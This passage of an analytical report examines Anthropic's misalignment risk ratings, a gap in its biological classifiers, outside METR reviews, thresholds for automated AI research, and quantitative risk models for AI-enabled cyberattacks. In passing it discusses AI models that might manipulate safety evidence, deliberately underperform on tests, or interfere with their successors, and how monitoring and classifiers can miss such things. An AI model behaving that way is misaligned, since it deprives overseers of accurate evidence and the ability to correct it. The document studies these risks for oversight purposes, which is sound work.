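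Anthropic's rating change follows the same logic. The break-ins made it more plausible that some step in the argument was wrong, though they did not reveal severe hidden misalignment. Mowshowitz agrees that uncertainty about the reasoning would justify "low" even for someone who found all of Anthropic's claims broadly convincing. This logic also counts against the earlier "very low" ratings, because the arguments for them could already have been flawed before anyone knew about the break-ins.

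### The gap in the biological safeguards

The gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers was a mistake of the kind Ord and colleagues warned about. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging on platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on the company's models, so its usual review systems never received the traffic. The Next Web reports that roughly 133 million exchanges went unfiltered. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers that Anthropic plans for.

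Anthropic overlooked the gap in its February report because it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Better measurements of the classifiers' performance would not have exposed the mistake, because nobody had checked whether the classifiers were running on those platforms.

A small gap in coverage can matter a lot when safeguards are otherwise good. If safeguards let through 4% of attempted harm wherever they run, but 5% of attempted harm goes through a channel where they do not run, the total share let through is 0.95 × 4% + 5% = 8.8%, more than twice the intended 4%.

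After finding the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that people had sent through the platforms. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models' defences. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. The review is fairly good evidence for this, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged any concerning conversations.

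Even so, the company changed its February rating for known weapons to "low". Its worry about similar gaps had some basis. In April, it had already learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained unauthorised access to models, including Mythos Preview, which was available to them for about two weeks without biological classifiers. Anthropic closed the route on the day of the tip and found no theft of model weights or customer data.

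Within six months, Anthropic had found a serious omission behind one of the few ratings in its first risk report. This is too little evidence to estimate a general error rate, and the correction changed the rating by only one step. Still, the omission makes the invented 5% chance of a flawed argument seem too low.

### Reviews of the assessment

Before publication, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. In a 24-minute review, the model described the misalignment section as candid and largely faithful, but part of it as "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for excluding data from training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model that has trained on a test may score well only because it has learned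 the expected answers.

Another criticism in the review was that Anthropic had removed one of the most informative incidents about alignment from the public version. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and said that with more time it would have addressed the first two in more detail. The criticisms are useful because Anthropic could check them against its own records. The praise is weaker evidence because the reviewer was one of the models whose trustworthiness was in question.

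METR published an outside review of the misalignment section on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

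METR (2026) had already raised similar doubts in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It found weaknesses in the reasoning and warned that alignment tests may be less informative if models recognise them as tests. METR also found that the February risk report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR cannot hold Anthropic to account because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The veto over the misalignment review supports part of this criticism. However, METR has publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning at least once, so its reviews are not a formality. Reviewers can expose a poor argument, but those who reviewed the misalignment section saw only what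 Anthropic had put in its report, so they had no independent way to discover something like the classifier gap.

### Whether anyone can check a verbal rating

Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk go back to October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed as of that summer.

| Date | Models | Rating |
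|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed as of summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "low" |

In April, Anthropic believed the risk had risen but kept its rating at "very low". In August it raised the rating, mainly because it was less certain. Someone comparing only the ratings would miss the change in Anthropic's view in April and might misread the higher rating in August as evidence that the models had become more dangerous.

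Readers can still check whether the ratings are consistent. Anthropic's total is a sum of risks, so it cannot be smaller than any one of them. Since the company rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", the total must be at least "low", as Mowshowitz notes. Taken literally, the ratings mean that Anthropic's arguments did not support a total of "very low" even before it allowed for extra uncertainty. The company could reply that it uses the same word for different amounts of risk, but then readers cannot combine its ratings.

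Verbal ratings are also hard to multiply. If "low" can mean anything from 2% to 20%, the product of two "low" probabilities can be anywhere from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 25, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether the result is negligible or alarming.

Numerical estimates would make these disagreements visible, but it would take a long time to learn which were right. Even ten years without a catastrophe would barely distinguish an annual chance of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100, because the probability of such a decade is about 99.9% in the first case and about 90% in the second.

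*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement. It gives the example of the engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle *Challenger* without large statistical trials to rely on. Rough numbers can mislead if people forget how rough they are, but a published range would at least let reviewers see whether a change in the rating came from a higher estimate or a wider range.

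Anthropic could also forecast events that happen often enough to check. For example, it could publish how many unauthorised actions it expects to find in the next six months, or what share of staged misbehaviour it expects its monitoring to catch. Accurate forecasts would not prove that the catastrophic risk was low, but repeated errors would be a reason to trust the main argument less.

The ratings also do little to trigger action. The extra duties in Anthropic's policy begin only when the company rates an industry-wide risk as high, well above "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly, although it had no plan to release Model 2. Anthropic did change its security and alignment practices in August, but it did so in response to the break-ins.

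According to the review by Mythos 5, senior people at Anthropic argued on both sides before the company raised the rating, even though the higher rating did not require a pause. If it had, those who wanted to keep "very low" would also have had a commercial argument. They could have defended that rating easily, because the company believed its case still supported it.

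## Automated AI research: a threshold that is hard to define and measure

Anthropic's policy imposes extra duties when industry-wide risk is rated "high" and also when a model crosses the threshold for automated research. Such a model counts as "highly capable", and the company may then have to delay its work or send a heavily redacted risk report to outside reviewers. In a November 2026 document for investors, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, although it did not think any of its existing models had.

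### Why the speed of research matters

Automated research is dangerous largely because it could bring on other dangers sooner. A company that tests whether a model can help with weapons is relying on having enough time to test the next model too. Anthropic warns that AI research alone could speed up progress until all the other threats in its policy "develop very quickly". *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from METR, cites economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate happen in months.

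Faster research also reduces safety margins. In the invented laboratory test used earlier, the alert had to be set at a score of 35% because scores were assumed to rise by at most 15 points between tests. If the pace of progress doubles and the company tests no more often, scores could rise by 30 points between tests, so the alert would have to drop to 20%, the score novices in that example got with only the internet. Testing twice as often would restore the margin, but it would not speed up safeguards that take months to build.

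People may also come to depend on AI for safety analysis. Anthropic expects that at this level AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and might be good enough at deception to manipulate the evidence.

There are no past cases from which to estimate the probability of such a runaway. But its early stages, unlike those of a biological attack, would happen inside the companies, where staff can try to measure them.

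### Three definitions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for automated research. The entries for OpenAI come from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, and those for Google DeepMind from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Threshold | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers, at costs within a factor of five | AI capabilities improve at twice the baseline rate, plausibly because of automation |
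| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | An AI agent that is better than human research scientists | A generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | AI progress becomes substantially faster than historical rates |

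A company whose rate of progress had doubled could meet Anthropic's threshold but would be far below the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's Critical level. Whether it met Google DeepMind's threshold would depend on the meaning of "substantially". Google DeepMind gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example in the February 2025 version of its framework, but later dropped the figure.

OpenAI's higher threshold has a stricter consequence, because the company promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the speedup has to last several months, so OpenAI could confirm it only after several months of very fast progress. OpenAI calls the speedup a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research agent. Anthropic can act earlier because its threshold covers a doubling that it either observes or expects.

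### From ninefold to 81-fold

Anthropic does not think its models are close to replacing its whole research staff, so the doubling matters more for now. The policy sets three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to factors such as more staff or computing power.
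- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the "effective scaleup" is 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company that doubles its rate achieves an 81-fold gain in one year. Because these gains multiply, an 18-fold gain (twice 9) would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

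In the same example, if computing power still grows threefold, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, so AI would have to help produce three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. If AI only doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the total yearly gain would be 3 × 9 = 27, which is one and a half times the normal rate of progress.

Anthropic also warns against confusing researchers' productivity with the rate of progress. In *When AI builds itself*, it reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this "almost certainly" overstates the real gain in productivity. Productivity is also an input to research, so doubling it would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

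### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic measures the doubling against two baselines, and progress must be twice as fast as both. The first is the fastest sustained rate the company has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. The second is the rate it would expect now without such help.

The July 2026 revision, version 3.4, thereby excludes a case in which AI does a lot of research but progress does not speed up. The first row of this invented example shows such a case, with progress measured in points per year on an index of ability.

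| Case | Fastest earlier rate | Rate expected now without AI | Actual rate | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ideas become scarcer, and AI makes up the difference | 10 | 5 | 10 | No, since progress is no faster than before |
| AI helps, but more staff and computing power do too | 10 | 12 | 20 | No, since 20 is only 1.7 times 12 |
| AI alone doubles the rate | 10 | 10 | 20 | Yes, if the other conditions hold |

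Excluding the first case is reasonable if the danger is that new abilities arrive faster than anyone can assess them, since steady progress leaves as much time for assessment as before. But a company in that position already depends on AI for half of its progress. Whatever the overall speed, people may understand less of what its systems are doing, and a misaligned model would have more chances to interfere with its successors.

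A company that uses AI also cannot observe the rate expected without it, so staff have to infer that rate from surveys, experiments and trends in other inputs.

Even the historical baseline involves a choice. Suppose progress was 10 points a year through 2024, 14 in 2025 and 22 in 2026. If AI contributed little in 2025 and the higher rate lasted long enough to count, the baseline is 14 and progress in 2026 was 1.6 times as fast. If AI was already responsible for much of the 2025 speedup, the baseline is 10 and progress in 2026 was 2.2 times as fast. The more AI helped with past research, the greater the risk that a company mistakenly includes that help in its baseline.

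### The February survey

In its February risk report, Anthropic rated the danger from automated research "very low", relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR explained why it found this inadequate in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026.

Anthropic surveyed employees because its models had reached the top of most of its automated tests. The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring option was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%, so even a unanimous result could not have supported a conclusion of "very low".

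Five of the 16 initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It still worried that employees might feel pushed towards reassuring answers, because Anthropic followed up selectively and the survey's introduction described the survey as a main input on "ruling out or in" the higher safety level. METR's trials with software developers had also made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their own work.

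Anthropic's argument had another gap, which a better survey would not have closed. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction, and that this might speed up progress enormously. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early proxy for research on weapons and other dangerous subjects. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to justify it.

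METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of it doing so. The absence of such reports is fairly good evidence about a model that many people can use, but it would be weaker evidence about one that a company keeps for its own researchers.

### A factor of about two

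METR recommended that Anthropic look at earlier signs of acceleration, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency. By August the company was reporting such indicators. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the public risk report put the speedup at "less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, in which the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

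The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether a company has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

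Another measure rose much faster. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It measures the share of work that AI leads, which could reach a quarter without research progressing any faster.

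METR's review of the August risk report was part of a larger investigation, in which a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

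These figures don't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, and compares the present rate of progress with the fastest rate before AI contributed much. The result is less clear if the baseline is a present-day Anthropic without AI. If the rate rose from 10 to 20 points and AI accounts for 8 of the extra 10, the rate without AI would be 12, as in the table's second row, and the speedup from AI would be about 1.7. The estimates are too rough to show that the threshold was not met, but they show that the answer can depend on the choice of baseline.

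Outsiders cannot do much better, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as necessary for getting the assessment at all, and suggests that Congress should ask to see the full version. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement.

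### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its filings had to describe risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
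- On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published the day before the last of these, said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because this threshold, unlike most capability thresholds, can describe the speed of a whole research programme as well as a single model.

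Acting on an expectation makes sense here because, as Anthropic told investors, much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time a series of finished models shows a faster trend, the research that produced them is over. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR lists forecasts about future models among the material it could not publish.

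According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported shortly before the shares began trading that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. The report probably refers to the determination of 10 November. "Activated" is stronger than the wording of the filing, in which Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

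### What the threshold required

Anthropic's plan for this level consists mainly of security and oversight. It will pursue unconventional research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers, and assess its models' alignment systematically. It also wants to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats from people or models, which it calls "eyes on everything". Another goal was to find ways around its own safeguards better than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed this goal on 6 October, ahead of its January 2027 target.

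None of this requires Anthropic to slow down. Its strongest promise to delay applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, and such evidence would be hard to find in a close race. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold, and it had not named any model that had.

The company did slow down somewhat, but outside this plan. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that on 19 October it promised a framework on the pace of AI development by that date. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company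 will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Anthropic accepted a delay without finding a danger or estimating its probability, which is closer to precaution than most of what its written policy requires. But the benefit may be small, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

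Amodei describes the measures as voluntary first steps towards a law that would include "speed limits" on self-improvement. Because they are voluntary, Anthropic can end them at any time. It could also end a commitment in its own policy at any time, but it would have to publish a new version of the policy.

### Learning or weakening?

Anthropic has rewritten this threshold while its models were approaching it. Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, included a lower threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Under the current policy, the threshold is the ability to replace the whole research staff. Version 2.2 also had a threshold for doubling the rate of progress, which called for security strong enough to stop state-level thieves. The current policy recommends security of about that strength for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to achieve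 it alone.

The timing of the July revision also looks bad, because Anthropic excluded the case of steady progress one week before the cut-off date for a risk report whose private version put the speedup just below two. The company writes the definition, chooses the baseline and makes the measurement, so it could adjust any of them to avoid an unwelcome result. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change their thresholds once models cross them, but thinks they should honour the old ones.

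On the other hand, nobody had seen AI speed up AI research when Anthropic wrote the earlier definitions. Version 2.2 used the average rate of progress from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. Anthropic roughly estimated that rate at a 35-fold effective scaleup a year, so doubling it meant about 1,000-fold a year. That rule had a fixed period and a number, but it measured progress by effective compute, which can miss gains from new training methods. The July version is based directly on capabilities. It also covers acceleration without full automation, a possibility METR had found missing from the February report's argument, and it requires only a plausible link to automation.

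The best evidence that Anthropic revised the threshold because of what it had learned is that it declared the new threshold met four months later, before its models had clearly shown a doubling. If it had rewritten the definition to avoid crossing the threshold, it could easily have justified waiting. The new definition is probably better, but Anthropic also had less reason to avoid meeting it than in 2025, because meeting it no longer required a particular level of security.

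Publishing the results under both the old and the new definition for a year after each revision would make the two easier to tell apart. If a model crossed only the old threshold, Anthropic would have to explain why crossing it no longer mattered.

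## Attempts to estimate the probabilities

Some researchers think companies can usefully estimate the probability of harms that have never happened. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies or regulators first decide how much risk is acceptable, and then how capable a model may be before it needs stronger safeguards. A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by more than one percentage point.

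Koessler and colleagues think such estimates are still too unreliable to base release decisions on. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding on a release. Risk thresholds would guide release decisions more directly if the estimates improved.

### Precedents from aviation and nuclear safety

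US aviation guidance from 1988 allows failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

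The closest precedent for the proposal is US nuclear regulation. Regulators use their safety goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements. Similarly, a company could use a risk threshold to decide which safeguards a model needs at a given level of ability.

Suppose a society accepts an added chance of 1 in 10,000 a year of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people, and experts estimate that 50 people a year would attempt one with a model's help. The model can then raise each person's chance of success by at most 2 in a million without exceeding the accepted risk. The company looks for the test score at which the model would give that much help and uses it as the capability threshold. If 500 people would try, the limit falls to 2 in 10 million. The capability threshold is therefore as uncertain as the number of attackers, but anyone who disagrees with it can see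 which number to dispute.

Koessler and colleagues observe that companies mostly ask whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and pay less attention to how likely the harm is. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if potential attackers have no access to the model. Measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would let a company check that it is no more tolerant of biological risks than of cyber risks. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide later that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

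Companies can't simply copy a risk limit from another industry. Many regulators use the same figure for an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million a year. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the likelihood they accept varies 100,000-fold, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The limit also depends on which risks it covers. US rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A limit for biological attacks alone should likewise be stricter than one for all AI catastrophes combined.

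### SaferAI's method

To connect a model's abilities to a probability of harm, a company needs a model of the risk. SaferAI, a research organisation that promotes risk management for AI, published a general method for building one in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. For cyberattacks, the researchers combined types of attacker, target and method. This can give 560 combinations, so they kept a few that were realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to change with AI.
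2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, from incident records and case studies.
4. Choose a measure of AI ability for each factor, usually a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how the factor would change as models get better at the benchmark.
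6. Combine the answers into a distribution of yearly damage.

Suppose an attack has three steps, with chances of success of 50%, 40% and 40%. Multiplying these gives an 8% chance that an attempt succeeds. If AI raises the chance at the first step to 75%, the overall chance rises to 12%.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting the attack | 20 | 25 | × 1.25 |
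| Attempts per group per year | 30 | 36 | × 1.2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 8% | 12% | × 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | × 1.1 |
| Expected damage per year | $9.6 million | $23.8 million | × 2.5 |

Each of the four changes is modest, but together they multiply the damage by about 2.5. The researchers draw the steps as branching diagrams, like engineers' event trees and fault trees, so that they can include an attacker's alternative routes. If an attacker has two independent ways in, with success rates of 30% and 40%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%.

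#### What the experts estimate

Step 5 depends on expert elicitation, a structured way of turning specialists' opinions into numbers. An expert looks at one benchmark task and imagines a model that can reliably do that task and every easier one, but nothing harder. The expert then estimates how likely a criminal group with this model is to get through a particular step of the attack, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true probability lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers as a group and revise them individually.

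A computer fits a distribution to each answer, draws one value for every factor, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. It takes all the values in a draw from the same expert, so that a pessimist's answers stay together. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the mean of the fitted distribution is

mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

where *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. With values of 10, 20 and 90, the mean is 30. The long upper tail pulls it well above the most likely value.

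### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. It measured AI ability with the benchmarks Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws.

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert (ten factors at five levels of AI ability), along with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts, made by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five security specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

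In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The estimates were higher still for an AI that could do every task in both benchmarks. The number of attackers contributed most to the increase in some scenarios, and the chance of success or the damage did in others. This is a problem for a capability threshold that covers only technical skill, because AI might do much of its harm by leading more people to attempt attacks.

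The expected damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. According to the simulated experts, AI of that period might hinder such skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. In the earlier example, narrowing the range from 10–90 to 15–30 lowers the mean from 30 to about 21, although the most likely value is still 20. A change in how experts express uncertainty can therefore make AI appear to reduce a risk.

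The "current" AI in these results is also more than a year old. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, is much more capable, so the higher estimates are probably more relevant now.

### How far the experts disagreed

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But the experts were also less sure how a very capable model would affect real attacks, which is the most important question for a safety policy.

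Some of the experts also seemed to misjudge their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

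The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The human experts' distribution was also so skewed that its mean was above the middle half of the values. A few very high values, for which the experts had the least evidence, therefore had a large effect on the expected damage.

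Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the results are better suited to comparisons, such as which step of an attack defenders should work on first.

#### Checking the estimates

There is some evidence that specialists can spot bad probability estimates. In an early test, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. But the test had only one reviewer, and the probabilities described attacks without AI, for which there are past cases.

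A better check is to compare a model's predictions with what happens later. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can do every task in BountyBench, ransomware groups will each carry out substantially more attacks that combine data theft with encryption. Security companies should be able to see such an increase. If a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses don't change, its makers have good reason to review it. A prediction of "significantly more damage" would be much harder to prove wrong.

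Catastrophes give much less feedback. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on the risk. But the limit is loose, and would-be attackers had no help from AI in most of those years.

### Updating a Bayesian network

SaferAI does its calculations with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow shows that one variable affects the probabilities of another. The cyber models use the network mainly in one direction, from benchmark scores to damage. They can't be used to work out, for example, how likely an attacker is to succeed at one step if they succeed at another.

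*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, published in January 2026 by Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes making more use of such networks. It criticises companies' thresholds for setting strict yes-or-no limits, using words such as "meaningful" and leaving baselines unclear. A few companies have used numbers. Magic, which develops AI for coding, set a threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework referred to a doubling of an attacker's productivity, but the company later removed that reference. The paper proposes breaking such a threshold into variables, estimating a probability for each, and updating the whole network whenever evidence arrives.

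Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its model writes phishing messages as well as an expert. In that case it puts the chance of intolerable harm at 40%, and otherwise at 5%. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 15.5%. The model then passes a test that an expert-level model would pass 90% of the time and a weaker one 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is expert-level becomes

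(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

and the chance of intolerable harm rises to about 28%. A colleague who started at 5% instead of 30% would now be at 19%, with an overall chance of about 12%. The test moved both of them upwards but did not bring them to agreement.

The company could also use the network in reverse, to find which developments would most likely explain a rise in successful attacks. Or it could change one input at a time to see which affects the result most. If the result hardly depends on how good the messages are but depends heavily on how well email filters work, the company knows to study the filters next.

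The network weights an expert's opinion as if it were a certain number of observations. An expert who estimates a 20% success rate might count as ten observations, two of them successes. If 45 of the next 90 real attempts succeed, the combined estimate is 47 out of 100, and the expert's opinion has little effect on it. For a catastrophe that never happens, there are no such attempts, so the opinion keeps its full weight indefinitely.

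Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with phishing, a favourable case because it is so common. They cite an experiment in which 54% of targets clicked on fully automated AI phishing, about as many as for phishing by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. An industry group counted 1,130,393 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. Even this large dataset can't show how much of the increase came from AI. The network also has to be maintained, because both its structure and its numbers will go out of date as attackers change their methods.

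### The demand for numbers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. It argues that safety policies should include estimates of the chance that a company's tests miss a danger and of the total risk that remains once its safeguards are in place.

SaferAI's risk models assume that tests measure an AI model's abilities accurately. Murray and colleagues expect that if they included the chance that tests understate those abilities, it would outweigh every other parameter. A weak test, or an AI model that deliberately underperforms, would make all the risk models too optimistic at once, so building more of them would not correct this. The researchers also have no figure for total risk, because they had to make each scenario narrow enough for experts to estimate.

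MIRI is therefore asking for the numbers that matter most to a release decision, which are also the hardest to produce. A company can partly estimate the first number by planting known dangerous abilities in a model and counting how often its testers find them. This would not measure how often the testers miss an ability that nobody thought to plant.

SaferAI also puts pressure on companies by scoring their policies. In a December 2025 assessment, it compared twelve policies with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve policies would score only 52%. Almost all the companies lost marks on risk tolerance because they had not stated in numbers how much risk they would accept.

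A low score for risk tolerance shows that a company has not published a limit, not that its models are more dangerous. SaferAI also develops the kind of risk model that earns credit under its criteria. But SaferAI's criticism is fair, because readers of a policy usually can't tell how much risk the company has accepted.

### False precision

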